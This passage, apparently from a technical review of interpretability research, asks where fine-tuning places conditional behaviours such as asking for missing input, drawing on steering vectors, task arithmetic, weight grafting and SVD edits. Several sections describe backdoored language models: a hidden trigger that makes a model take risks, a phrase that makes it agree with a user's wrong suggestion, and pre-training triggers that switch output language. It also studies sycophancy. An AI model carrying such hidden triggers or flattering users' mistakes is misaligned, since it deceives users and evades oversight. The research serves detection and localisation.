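Training a fixed vector from scratch worked better, matching or beating the adapters on the risk, location and function tasks. However, in the location and function tasks they added the vector only at the tokens of the disguised name, so they supplied the condition by hand. In the risk task they always added it at the last token before the model's answer, but that task needs no gate because the model should always make the same kind of choice.

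Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, studied behavioural self-awareness in models fine-tuned with as little as one rank-1 adapter in a single layer. A model has behavioural self-awareness if it can describe a tendency it acquired in fine-tuning, without training on such descriptions. They used models trained to take financial risks, write insecure code, or manoeuvre another player into saying a secret word. They compared the single adapter with rank-32 adapters on every matrix, then replaced it with one fixed vector. The table gives the share of answers that correctly described the tendency.

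| Change to the model | Financial risk | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapters, all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| One rank-1 adapter, best layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Fixed vector taken from that adapter | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| Fixed vector trained directly | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

A fixed vector recovers nearly all of the single adapter's effect. But all the test questions were about the trained tendency, so the results give hit rates but no false-alarm rates. A vector that made a model call itself reckless in every conversation would score just as well.

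The vectors for financial risk and insecure code were nearly at right angles, and each produced correct descriptions of the other tendency in only 10% to 22% of answers. Self-description thus seems to have no shared direction across these two subjects, so requests for missing text and requests for a missing year may not share one either.

Even within a single task, different directions can produce the same behaviour. When Wang and colleagues retrained a vector for the same function from different random starting points, the vectors had low cosine similarity. In emergent misalignment, a rank-1 adapter's b and a direction computed from average activations both produce the behaviour, yet their similarity is only 0.04. A direction that produces a behaviour when added may therefore differ from the one learned in fine-tuning.

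### A constant vector with a conditional effect

The trigger task needs a gate, since the same model must choose riskily with the trigger and safely without it. Wang and colleagues trained a fixed vector that they added to the last token on every prompt. The model then chose correctly on nearly 100% of new examples of the same kind, with and without the trigger. This is surprising because a vector that is the same on every prompt seems unable to provide a gate.

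Their proposed explanation relies on attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. Attention computes query, key and value vectors for each token. The last token's query combines with each earlier token's key to give a score, and the scores determine how much of each token's value the last token receives. Adding a constant vector to the last token changes its query by a constant amount, but the effect on the scores depends on which keys are in the prompt.

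Suppose the last token attends to ten earlier tokens, each with a score of 0, so each gets a tenth of the attention. One of them is the trigger, and its value pushes the model towards risk. If the added vector raises the trigger's score to 4 and leaves the others at 0, the trigger's share rises to e⁴/(e⁴ + 9), or 86%. If the prompt has no trigger, every score stays at 0 and nothing changes. The added vector is the same in both cases. The condition comes from the match between query and key, which the model computes with unaltered weights.

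To test this, Wang and colleagues used activation patching, which copies some activations from one run of a model into another. They ran the model without the added vector, saved the last token's queries, and put them into the run with the vector, from various starting layers through the last layer. The trigger lost its effect when they replaced the queries in every layer, so the vector works at least partly by changing where the last token attends.

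The test does not show that the last token attends to the trigger in particular, because replacing every query undoes all changes in the last token's attention, including any unrelated to the trigger. Wang and colleagues present the result as preliminary evidence. A more specific test would replace the queries of individual heads (the separate units of attention within a layer) or block attention only to the trigger's tokens.

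The histogram of cosine similarities omits the trigger task, which limits comparison with the other three tasks and leaves no evidence that an adapter trained on it adds near-parallel vectors. The adapter and the fixed vector both failed the later test of reporting the trigger, scoring below the original model. The finding therefore covers conditional choices on prompts like those in training, and provides little evidence about how such a condition generalises.

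A missing input is also a different kind of condition, because the gate must respond to something that isn't there. Attention could still implement this condition if the constant vector both pushed directly towards a request on every prompt and directed the last token's attention to any text after the instruction. If the direct push raises the request's logit by 4 and the text's value lowers it by 6, the net effect is +4 on a stripped prompt and −2 on a complete one. The model would then make the request by default and the text would suppress it, so no component would detect absence. Nobody has tested this on the grammar prompt.

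### Traces on unrelated text

If an adapter's gate hardly closes, fine-tuning on a narrow subject should alter activations on text about other subjects. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found this in models trained on false facts, harmful advice, a word-guessing game and a hidden preference for cats. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 random samples of web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens.

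When Minder and colleagues added this difference back to the fine-tuned model's activations at greater strength, the model wrote text resembling its training data. A model trained on false baking facts, for example, produced recipes. They then gave the differences to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it what each of 33 models had learned. The agent identified the broad subject for 91% of the models after sending each one up to five prompts. An agent without the differences identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

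They also tested whether these traces affect the model's predictions by replacing only the component of the fine-tuned activation along the trace's direction with the original model's value. In three models trained on false facts, this made predictions of the training data worse, so the trace was useful there. On ordinary text, predictions improved in two of the models and got worse in the third. For those two, at least, the trace looks like overfitting, a constant shift in the activations that helped during training because every example was about the same thing.

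Mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removed the traces. One ordinary document for every ten training documents weakened them considerably, and with equal numbers of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. In some cases the models also learned the false facts less well.

Whether a missing-input request leaves such a trace probably depends on the data. If every fine-tuning example ended in a request, the simplest solution would be a constant push towards asking. In Alpaca, few prompts have missing content, so the same push would raise the loss on most of the other examples. Fine-tuning a model only on stripped prompts to isolate the behaviour may therefore produce a different mechanism from the one in an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

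### What deleting part of a gate should do

The results so far concern what an update adds. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, studies the effect of taking part of a conditional computation away. The theory writes the model's internal output on a prompt x as

F(x) = F₀(x) + α₁(x)v₁ + … + αₖ(x)vₖ

where F₀ is the unconditional part. Each remaining term consists of a fixed direction v and a coefficient α that depends on the prompt, and Khemais calls such a pair a carrier. It has the same form as b(a·h). The match is exact for one common weight edit. If W is the output matrix of an attention head and u is a vector of length 1, replacing W with W(I − uuᵀ) deletes exactly one term, whose direction is Wu and whose coefficient is the dot product of u with the head's activation.

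The sign of a score s(x) determines which of two branches the model follows. For the grammar prompt, s could be the logit for a request minus the logit for a correction. A matched pair is then a stripped prompt with a positive score and the complete version of the same prompt with a negative score.

The proofs assume that the terms combine by addition, that deleting some of them leaves the rest of the computation unchanged, and that the score is a linear function of F. A fourth assumption, that the condition occupies only a few directions, gives a reason to look for carriers, but none of the proofs use it.

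The main theorem describes a collapse, in which a deletion makes the model treat both prompts alike. Suppose the model asks for the text when a prompt's score is positive. The stripped prompt scores +3 and the complete one −5, and a carrier contributes +4 and −4 to these scores. Deleting the carrier leaves both scores at −1, so the model never asks. If the original scores were instead +5 and −3, deleting the same carrier would leave both at +1, and the model would always ask.

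In general, deletion moves both scores to the average of the two original scores if and only if the deleted contributions cancel across the pair, as +4 and −4 do, and nothing that remains distinguishes the prompts. A gate that contributes only when the text is absent fails the first condition. Suppose it contributes +8 on the stripped prompt and 0 on the complete one, and the original scores are +3 and −5. Deleting it leaves both scores at −5, so the model no longer asks on either prompt, as a researcher would hope. The surprising outcome, where deletion makes the model ask on both prompts, requires a carrier that also suppresses the request when the text is present.

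Another theorem explains why activation patching and deletion can disagree. Patching a carrier from the stripped prompt into the complete one changes the score by the carrier's contribution on the stripped prompt minus its contribution on the complete prompt. Deleting it removes only its contribution on the complete prompt. Suppose the complete prompt scores −1 and has two carriers, each contributing −0.5 there and +1 on the stripped prompt. Patching either one raises the score by 1.5, to +0.5, and the model outputs a request for text that the prompt already contains. Deleting either one raises the score by only 0.5, to −0.5, and the behaviour doesn't visibly change. Each carrier therefore appears able to control the behaviour alone when patched, but dispensable when deleted.

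The last theorem quantifies an error caused by assuming that deletions leave everything else unchanged. An attention head feeds the MLP in its own layer, so deleting part of the head also changes what the MLP computes. The simple sum leaves out this change, which is g(r − η) − g(r), where r is the MLP's usual input, η is what the deleted part used to add to it, and g is normalisation followed by the MLP. For small η, the change is about −g′(r)η, where g′ is the derivative of g. If g's curvature is bounded, the remainder grows at most with the square of η's size. The error is zero when the edit changes only the MLP.

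### Testing the theory

Khemais trained five small networks on an associative-recall task. The prompt lists three pairs of symbols, each a key and its value, followed by a marker and one more symbol. After marker A, this last symbol is the key to look up. After marker B, it is the key changed by a fixed substitution, which the network must reverse before looking up the value. The marker is the condition, and a collapsed network makes a recognisable error: it either reverses the substitution after marker A or fails to reverse it after marker B.

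Deleting carriers did produce such errors, most strikingly in the network trained from random seed 44. Removing one direction from a single attention head made this network reverse the substitution on 93% of the marker A prompts, while it stayed 96% correct on marker B. Also removing part of the same layer's MLP made the network instead read the symbol literally on 98% of the marker B prompts, while it was almost always correct on marker A. In the idealised model, any two deletions that meet the theorem's conditions for a given pair must produce the same collapse, so at least one of these edits must have violated those conditions. Khemais's measurements suggest that the larger edit did, because the contributions it deleted were far from cancelling.

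Testing a small weight edit may not reveal what a larger edit that includes it would do. For example, the small edit might stop a model from asking for missing text, while the larger one might make it ask every time.

Across all 39 possible deletions in the five networks, a tolerant version of the theorem's conditions guaranteed a collapse for only 10% of the prompt pairs, although 44.5% did collapse. The size of the error from interacting parts was a better guide to the theory's accuracy. The larger this error, the less often the idealised model predicted the edited network's answers (rank correlation −0.83). In the first 14 deletions, a clear gap in the error seemed to separate the cases the theory described well from those it didn't. The gap disappeared when Khemais examined the other 25, and the paper withdraws the proposed threshold. The correlation was similar (−0.90) in a single network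 trained on a different recall task.

*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) ran a larger test for the same pattern in a language model not trained for the purpose. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, can work out who received an object in a sentence about two named people. For each of five pairs of sentences, Khemais found six components that seemed to carry this choice and set their outputs to zero. The difference in score between the two sentences fell to between 17% and 40% of its original size in four pairs, and to 76% in the fifth.

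Deletions that span several layers are also harder to predict. In the small networks, the error from interactions between layers was typically about twice the total from interactions within layers, and the two often partly cancelled. The theory doesn't bound the cross-layer error, so its guarantees don't cover a gate spread over several layers.

### Weights that fine-tuning never changed

The constant-vector experiment bears most directly on localisation. If one fixed vector can produce a conditional choice, fine-tuning may only need to have the effect of such a vector, while the original weights detect the condition. The mechanism for detecting it would then lie in weights that fine-tuning never changed. This fits the finding that Llama-2 models were generally better at recognising incomplete tasks before instruction tuning than after it.

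Triggers planted during pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text, also seem to use parts of the model that serve other purposes. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models in which a trigger switches the output language. They compared the ten attention heads most involved in processing the trigger with the ten normally most involved in choosing the output language. The overlap they report corresponds to three to six shared heads, depending on model size.

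The reuse is only partial, though. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) finds that, in an 8-billion-weight model from the same family, early attention heads combine the trigger's tokens into a signal at the last position. A simple classifier trained to read the language from the activations still labels them as English well into the later layers, although the output will be French, so the signal evidently travels in directions that the classifier doesn't use. In both studies the model learned the trigger during pre-training, when all the weights were changing together, so they can't show that later fine-tuning reuses an existing gate in the same way.

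Fine-tuning also appears to write the condition into the weights it changes. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to agree with a user's wrong suggestion whenever a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" came first. Khilar then ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight changes in selected early layers acted on it, compared with the changes from harmless fine-tuning. In the main test, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 separately trained models, which had six different trigger phrases between them. Yet restoring all the examined weights to their original values left the behaviour intact on 97% of triggered prompts.

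The condition was clearly visible in the examined weights, but the behaviour didn't depend on them. More than one part of the model seems to have been able to produce the behaviour, because restoring any four neighbouring layers didn't remove it. To remove it from three models, Khilar had to restore the first 7, 9 and 15 layers respectively. A detector visible in the weight update may therefore be one of several, or a by-product of training, and an intervention is needed to find out whether the behaviour depends on it.

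Training a fixed vector would be a simple first test for the missing-input request. A researcher could take a model that rarely asks for missing text, freeze its weights, and train one vector, added to the last token of every prompt, on stripped prompts and their complete versions. If the model then had a high hit rate and a low false-alarm rate on new prompts, the original weights could already distinguish the two kinds of prompt, and fine-tuning would not have needed to build a gate. A failure would be less informative, since the original weights might contain a gate that a vector added only at the last token cannot activate.

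## Weight comparisons and transplants

A researcher who has both a fine-tuned model and its original can look for the gate without training anything new. Copying part of the weight update into the original model, or undoing part of it in the fine-tuned one, tests whether that part matters. The two models need the same architecture and, in practice, a common ancestor, because weights in the same position in separately trained models have no particular relation to each other.

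### Task vectors and weight disentanglement

When fine-tuning teaches a single task, researchers also call the weight update a task vector, a term from *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). The task vector for task t is τₜ = θₜ − θ₀, where θ₀ is the original weights and θₜ is the weights after fine-tuning on t. Adding several task vectors to the original weights produced one model that did well on all the tasks. Subtracting a vector removed a behaviour, such as writing toxic text, with little loss of performance on other tasks.

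It's a little surprising that this works, since a task vector can change every weight in the model and the other tasks use the same weights. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, attribute it to a property they call weight disentanglement. Suppose each task t has its own set of inputs Dₜ, and no input belongs to two sets. A model f is disentangled if, over some range of multipliers α,

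f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = f(x; θ₀ + αₜτₜ) when x is in Dₜ, and

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = f(x; θ₀) when x is in none of the sets.

In words, each vector changes the model's output on its own task's inputs and nowhere else.

For a vector that taught a model to request missing text, this sets a requirement on the gate that is stricter than a false-alarm rate of zero. When a grammar prompt includes the text to correct, the edited model must give exactly the output it gave before the edit. A vector that shortened the model's corrections would therefore fail, even if the model never asked for text it already had.

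The usual measurement, which Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call the disentanglement error, is looser than the definition. For a pair of tasks, it is how often adding one task's vector changes the predicted label on the other task's inputs. It leaves out changes too small to alter the label, and it doesn't test the second line of the definition because it only uses inputs from the two tasks. In CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, the error was small near the original weights and grew when the multipliers went above 1.

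### Why near-linear behaviour is not enough

An older explanation for task arithmetic was that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the model's output changes almost linearly:

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ·∇f(x; θ₀)

Here ∇f lists how quickly the output changes as each weight increases. The effects of several task vectors then add up, but a task vector τₜ can still change the output on inputs from other tasks. Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025) point out in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning* that a linear model is disentangled only if τₜ·∇f(x; θ₀) = 0 for every input x from every other task.

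A model with two weights shows the difference. Let f be the model's preference for asking over correcting, and suppose ∇f is (2, 1) on the stripped grammar prompt and (1, 1) on the complete one. Training on the stripped prompt alone moves the weights along (2, 1), which raises the preference for asking by 5 on the stripped prompt and by 3 on the complete one. Much of the change therefore leaks to the complete prompt, even though the model is exactly linear. The update (1, −1) raises the preference by 1 on the stripped prompt and does not change it on the complete one, but nothing in ordinary training favours that update unless the data also includes complete prompts.

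Linearity isn't necessary either. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on eight image-classification tasks and added all eight task vectors to the original weights, which raised average accuracy from 48.4% to 71.4% in the smallest model. Applying the same vectors to a linear approximation of the model gave only 57.1%, so the non-linear part of the model's response contributed to the gain. However, subtracting a task's vector removed that task more effectively when the model was linearized before fine-tuning. Accuracy on the subtracted task fell to 10.9% on average, compared with 24.0% in the ordinary model, with about the same small loss on a control task.

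### Two prompts with the same instruction

The definition of disentanglement assumes that no input belongs to two tasks. Stripped and complete grammar prompts formally satisfy this assumption, since no prompt both has and lacks its text. But both kinds of prompt contain the same instruction, and the model presumably processes it with mostly the same computation.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, treat each column of a weight matrix as extracting one feature, and say that a task uses a feature if the output on that task's inputs is sensitive to it. They prove that two task vectors can't interfere if the tasks use entirely separate features and the model behaves linearly. Separate features are plausible for their example of classifying cars and reading handwritten digits, but much less plausible for two prompts that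 both begin "Correct the grammar of the following text". Where tasks share a feature, the proof no longer applies, and Liu and colleagues expect interference.

Separation is still possible without the guarantee. In the two-weight example, both prompts depend on both weights, but (1, −1) affects only one prompt because its effects on the complete prompt cancel. This cancellation must come from either the training data or a method designed to produce it.

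Liu and colleagues propose a method of the second kind, which adds a penalty during fine-tuning to push the columns of the weight update towards right angles with one another. The penalty improved several kinds of task arithmetic in their experiments. In support, they observe that the columns in a trained CLIP model already meet at close to 90 degrees. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because random vectors with hundreds of entries also do.

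It is also hard in practice to decide what counts as the task. Fine-tuning only on stripped prompts can push the model towards asking regardless of the prompt, while fine-tuning on a realistic mixture produces a vector that also includes the effects of everything else in the mixture. Neither subtraction yields a vector that makes the model ask when the text is missing and leaves its behaviour otherwise unchanged.

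### Training only the least sensitive weights

Iurada and colleagues try to make separable updates by restricting which weights can change. Their method, TaLoS, measures each weight's sensitivity as the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the model's own predictions with respect to that weight. It then freezes the most sensitive weights, usually 90% to 99% of the total, and fine-tunes the rest.

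The idea depends on roughly the same weights being insensitive for every task, since someone fine-tuning on one task may have no data from the others. Iurada and colleagues checked this by using one task's data to find the least sensitive tenth of the weights, then deleting them. Performance on the other tasks barely changed.

TaLoS worked well on images. In the smallest CLIP model, subtracting a TaLoS vector cut accuracy on the target task from 47.7% to 11.0%, while subtracting a vector from ordinary fine-tuning cut it to 24.0%. TaLoS worked less well on language. In T5-Large, a text model, it cut target accuracy from 51.7% to 37.2%, compared with 41.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. With every method, it was hard to remove a language task without hurting the control task.

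Like TaLoS, LoTA trains a small share of the weights, but it chooses those that matter most for the task. In the image models, LoTA vectors interfered with one another far more than TaLoS vectors did. Localising a task in the weights most important to it therefore made the task harder to separate from others, at least in those models.

TaLoS may not help much with the grammar prompt. The mathematical bound behind it limits how far the update can change the output on any input, including the inputs it is supposed to change, and Iurada and colleagues acknowledge that a bound of zero would mean the model had learned nothing. Weights that hardly affect the complete prompt probably hardly affect its stripped twin either, whereas a gate has to change the output a lot on one and little on the other.

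### Grafting a small set of weights

Task vectors move the whole update at once. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, asked how little of it would do. Their method, model grafting, uses a mask γ with a 1 for each weight to take from the fine-tuned model and a 0 for each weight to leave at its original value:

θ_graft = γ ⊙ θ_ft + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_pre

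The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. If four weights were (1, 4, 2, 7) before fine-tuning and (1.5, 3, 2.1, 9) after it, the mask (0, 1, 0, 0) gives (1, 3, 2, 7).

To find a good mask, Panigrahi and colleagues started with the 0.001% of weights that had moved the most. They then let each entry of the mask take values between 0 and 1, so that gradient descent could adjust it, and ran 100 steps to lower the loss on the task. Each weight's two possible values stayed fixed, and only the mask that chooses between them changed.

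They tested this on RoBERTa, a model with about 100 million weights, fine-tuned on 13 text-classification tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. Grafts of at most 0.01% of the weights, fewer than 8,500, kept over 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. With the larger training sets, accuracy dropped by an average of 0.7 percentage points on single-sentence tasks and 3.4 points on two-sentence tasks. In GPT-2, the grafts needed about 0.05% of the weights.

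These are old models and easy tasks by current standards, but the result is still the clearest case of a learned ability fitting into a tiny part of a weight update. However, "95% of the accuracy" includes whatever the original model could already do. If the original scores 70%, the fine-tuned model 90% and the graft 86%, the graft retains 96% of the accuracy but only 80% of the improvement. In their later experiments with several tasks, Panigrahi and colleagues measure the share of the improvement retained. That would be the right measure for missing-input requests, since the original model may already make some.

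The result also depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The main experiments used plain gradient descent. With AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight and is far more common for language models, small grafts of a single task performed badly. Adding a penalty on the total movement of the weights restored their performance, as did training on eight tasks together without the penalty. Instruction tuning also involves many tasks, so this is mildly encouraging for grafting a request out of an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

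In the model trained on eight tasks, the regions for different tasks hardly overlapped, though those for similar tasks overlapped slightly more. Grafting one region mostly helped its own task and close relatives. Sometimes the benefit went only one way. For two tasks that both involve recognising paraphrases, grafting the region for one helped with the other, but not the reverse.

Grafts can also differ from the fine-tuned model in ways that accuracy doesn't reveal. On one question-answering task, the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 10.2 percentage points after fine-tuning but only 1.0 in the graft. The search did not optimize for this improvement. A search that used only stripped prompts could just as easily leave out the weights that suppress the request when the text is present. The graft would then make the request whether or not the text was there, and its hit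 rate on stripped prompts would not reveal the problem.

### Changing the weights token by token

An ordinary graft uses one mixed set of weights for the whole prompt. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) vary the mixture from token to token. The model might process the first few tokens with its original weights, switch to the fine-tuned weights for a name, and switch back. Later tokens attend to the keys and values of earlier ones, so a token processed with the original weights can still use what the fine-tuned weights computed earlier.

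Swapping weights is meant to avoid a weakness of activation patching. Replacing an activation also erases the information it accumulated from earlier layers, so it's hard to know whether the part under study computed the information or only passed it along. Swapping weights leaves the incoming information unchanged and changes what the model does with it.

Nief and colleagues fine-tuned four small models, with 1 to 3 billion weights each, on invented facts about 1,000 films and their casts, stated in several phrasings. They tested the models with prompts of the form "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with" and counted an answer as correct if the right name began with one of the model's five most likely next tokens.

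Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token nearly restored the fine-tuned model's performance. Using them everywhere except those two places, which is the same as restoring the original weights there in the fine-tuned model, reduced accuracy almost to zero. The first test checks whether the fine-tuned weights at those places are sufficient, and the second checks whether they are necessary. In some models and phrasings, either place alone was enough to produce many of the answers. The fine-tuned model could attach the fact to the name as it processed the name, or retrieve the fact just before answering.

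They then tried to narrow down the second route. They trained one model on each film pairing in a single direction, always naming the same actor first, and another on both directions. Models trained in one direction usually can't answer in the other, so the first model had learned the form of the task without the facts under test. Moving a few parts from the second model to the first at the last token supplied most of the missing ability to answer. In Gemma and Llama, these parts were the MLPs in the last quarter of the layers and the attention output matrices. For the rest of the attention mechanism, training on the form of the task was enough.

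This evidence is limited because the prompts were short and repetitive, the models were small, and mixing weights sometimes made a model fall back on common words like "the". A follow-up with Wikipedia articles about recent films showed a similar pattern, but each route on its own was weaker.

The design would suit the grammar prompt, although a missing text has no token of its own, unlike the name in a film fact. The absence is first detectable at the token after the instruction, usually a marker that ends the user's turn. A researcher would therefore want to switch weights separately at the instruction, at the markers and at the last token before the reply. If fine-tuned weights at the last token alone produced the request for the missing text on stripped prompts but not on complete ones, the original weights must already have encoded the absence somewhere in a form the fine-tuned weights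 could use. If the request appeared only when the fine-tuned weights were also used at the instruction tokens, fine-tuning would have changed how the model processes the instruction.

### Sycophancy in one matrix

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with a user's mistaken opinion, is also a conditional behaviour, with the user's opinion as the condition. In a recent paper, *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, Noël reports that sycophancy runs through a single MLP matrix in ten of eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion weights.

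The method uses singular value decomposition, which rewrites any matrix W as a sum:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term responds to activations along v and writes its output along u, so it has the same form as a rank-one gate. The singular value σ sets its strength, and the terms are ordered from strongest to weakest. Noël weakened the dominant part of one matrix in each model. *Belief Without Justification*, Noël's companion paper, reports that this lowered the rate of sycophantic answers by 31 to 77 percentage points in ten of the eleven models. Strengthening the dominant part raised the rate by 18 points on otherwise neutral inputs. In the eleventh model, Mistral-7B-v0.3, the behaviour was spread across many terms and the edit failed, as Noël had predicted from the singular values alone.

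If one edit can raise and lower the behaviour, that is good evidence that the behaviour depends on the edited part of the matrix, but weaker evidence that this part is specific to sycophancy. The strongest term of a full weight matrix is likely to serve many purposes, and Noël finds that heavy compression at the chosen layer also damages other capabilities non-linearly, though a carefully chosen amount made one small Gemma model less sycophantic and better at reasoning. If strengthening the direction produces agreement on neutral inputs, the direction may encode the response but little of the condition, in which case the mechanism that triggers the response is somewhere else.

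The edit also doesn't show that fine-tuning put the behaviour there, because Noël decomposes the finished matrix, which contains the original weights as well as the update. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 models from five families at successive stages of training. Every base model, which had only pre-training, already shifted its answer towards a claim placed before the question, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. The weight update might therefore be the wrong place to look for this behaviour. Giving up an answer after the user objects, however, was largely absent from base models and present in every later version.

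Yao and colleagues' way of measuring this is useful well beyond sycophancy. They distinguish the gap, how far the model's own answer leads the suggested one in log-probability, from the push, how much of that lead the suggestion removes. The answer flips to the suggestion only if the push is at least as large as the gap, so a push of 2 is enough when the gap is 1 but not when it is 3. An edit that lowers the flip rate may therefore have made the model firmer in its answers, by widening the gap, without making it less responsive to the user, which would require a smaller push.

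Another result on sycophancy fits less well with a single essential location. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found directions in the activations that reproduced most of several kinds of sycophancy when added to neutral prompts, but removing the same directions from sycophantic runs changed the behaviour by less than 7%. The model therefore had other ways to produce the behaviour.

### Large weight changes and important ones

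The largest weight changes may have little effect on a given set of prompts. The LessWrong post *svd on weight differences for model auditing* applies singular value decomposition to the weight update, where the largest singular value is the most that the update can stretch any activation. But the prompts may not produce activations that the update stretches that much. Suppose an update adds 10 times an activation's first entry and 0.1 times its second. On prompts whose activations are all close to (0, 5), the large change adds almost nothing and the small one adds about 0.5.

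Panigrahi and colleagues had already found that a mask of the most-changed weights worked much worse than the one their search found, particularly for small grafts. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, found a similar mismatch for whole layers in newer models.

One study used six sets of related models with 3 to 14 billion weights, each containing a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a model trained for long reasoning. For each model, it measured how similar the activations at every point were to those at every other point. It then used a technique from brain imaging to turn these similarities into a position for each layer on a single axis. Comparing the base and reasoning models showed which layers had shifted the most relative to the rest. Across twelve comparisons, the size of a layer's shift was essentially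 uncorrelated with the size of its weight change (median rank correlation −0.014).

A shift on this axis is only descriptive, so Lee and colleagues tested it with transplants. In each set, they chose one run of neighbouring layers, between 15% and 35% of the model, and copied those layers whole from the reasoning model into the instruction-tuned one. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.2 to 5.1 percentage points on three sets of maths problems. Transplants of the same width where the weights had changed most did worse in all 18 comparisons, and transplants that included none of the chosen layers lowered accuracy on average.

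The gains are modest and not universal, and the layers chosen depended on the problems used to find them. Layers chosen with very hard problems transferred less well, even to other hard problems. Still, the two studies, which use very different methods and models, are both evidence against ranking weights by how far they moved.

Lee and colleagues also ran one transplant in both directions. They copied six layers from a medical model into its instruction-tuned parent, which raised the parent's score on medical exam questions from 63.2% to 69.6%, about two thirds of the way to the medical model's 73.0%. Putting the parent's versions of those layers into the medical model did not clearly change its score, which was 73.8% after the swap. The medical model therefore did not need its own versions of the six layers to keep its score, even though they gave the parent much of the medical skill.

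### Sufficient in which host?

Khemais's theory predicts that patching and deletion will disagree in a similar way when either of two parts can produce the behaviour alone. If the behaviour needs both parts, transplanting one fails and removing one destroys the behaviour. A failed transplant therefore doesn't prove that a part is irrelevant, and a successful one doesn't prove that the fine-tuned model relies on it. Khilar's trigger study used the same kind of removal test, and the behaviour survived when early layers were restored.

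Even when a graft succeeds, a completely different set of weights might have restored the behaviour equally well, because the search has millions to choose from. Excluding the first set and searching again tests this directly. The search also uses the task's loss, so it can do some of the learning itself. Running the same search on a model fine-tuned for something unrelated tests for that. If this also produces a mask that makes the model ask for missing text, the first mask is weak evidence of where the original fine-tuning put the behaviour.

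The result of a transplant also depends on the host model. Three of the six transplants Lee and colleagues made led to gains on problems that neither the donor nor the host had solved, so the new ability came from the combination. A transplant can therefore fail in one host and succeed in another, because some hosts are already closer to showing the behaviour.

None of these transplants involved a missing-input request, where the effect of the graft would be especially hard to separate from that of the host, the original model. Suppose the original model never asks for missing text but does react to its absence. The logit for a request is 1 below the logit for a correction on the stripped prompt and 6 below it on the complete one. A graft that adds 3 to the request logit on every prompt leaves it 2 above on the stripped prompt and 3 below on the complete one. If the model always picks the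 likelier reply, it now asks for the text only on the stripped prompt, so its hit rate and false-alarm rate on this pair are perfect. The graft would appear to have transferred the whole conditional behaviour, even though it raised the request logit equally on both prompts and the difference between them came from the host.

The two rates can't reveal this, so a researcher would measure how much the graft raises the request logit on each prompt of a matched pair. Equal increases mean that the host already distinguished the two prompts. Unequal increases are harder to interpret, because the graft might contain a detector or interact with one in the host. Even a constant vector can interact with a detector in the host by changing where the last token attends. To distinguish these cases, the researcher could replace the graft's contribution at each token with its average over many prompts. If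 the increases stay unequal, the condition comes from the host.

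## Decomposing training gradients into shared directions

The weight update is a single list of numbers, so anyone who wants to transplant part of it has to decide which weights belong together. Training gradients provide more information because each example has its own gradient. If the examples that end in "Please provide the input" all push the weights in a similar direction, comparing thousands of gradients should reveal that direction.

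The Gradient Atoms method searches for shared directions without a list of behaviours to look for, whereas influence functions score training examples against a behaviour the researcher has already chosen. Rosser extracted 500 directions, or atoms, and linked two of them to requests for missing or unclear input. Rosser describes this behaviour as apparently separable from others in gradient space. This is the most direct published claim about the missing-input request, and no other group appears to have repeated the experiment.

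An older forum post, *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability*, shows why it helps to look for directions instead of individual weights. It describes recording every weight change that each training example caused in a three-layer language model with 12.2 million weights. Examples containing the word "war" repeatedly changed the weights of one neuron by unusually large amounts. Among cases where the model predicted "war" with the neuron on, off, or both, switching it off changed the prediction 56% of the time. But predictions of "film", "song" and "road" changed about as often. The method failed almost completely for one neuron in the first layer, because switching it off affected 330 different words and the gradients had identified only eight of them.

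### Gradients and curvature

The first step is to compute a gradient for each training example xᵢ:

gᵢ = ∇L(θ; xᵢ)

Here L is the loss and θ is the trainable weights. With 5,000 examples and 2.2 million weights, the table has 11 billion numbers. The gradients describe how the fine-tuned weights would move if training continued, which can differ from how they moved during training.

The difference matters when the data teaches a behaviour inconsistently, as Alpaca does. Suppose again that a model can reply to a stripped prompt only with a request or a made-up result, and that it makes a request with probability q. The loss has slope −(1 − q) with respect to the request's logit on examples that end in a request, and slope q on examples that end in a made-up result, so the two kinds of example push the logit in opposite directions. If q equals the share of requests in the data, the slopes average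 to zero and training no longer changes q on average, but the individual gradients can still be large.

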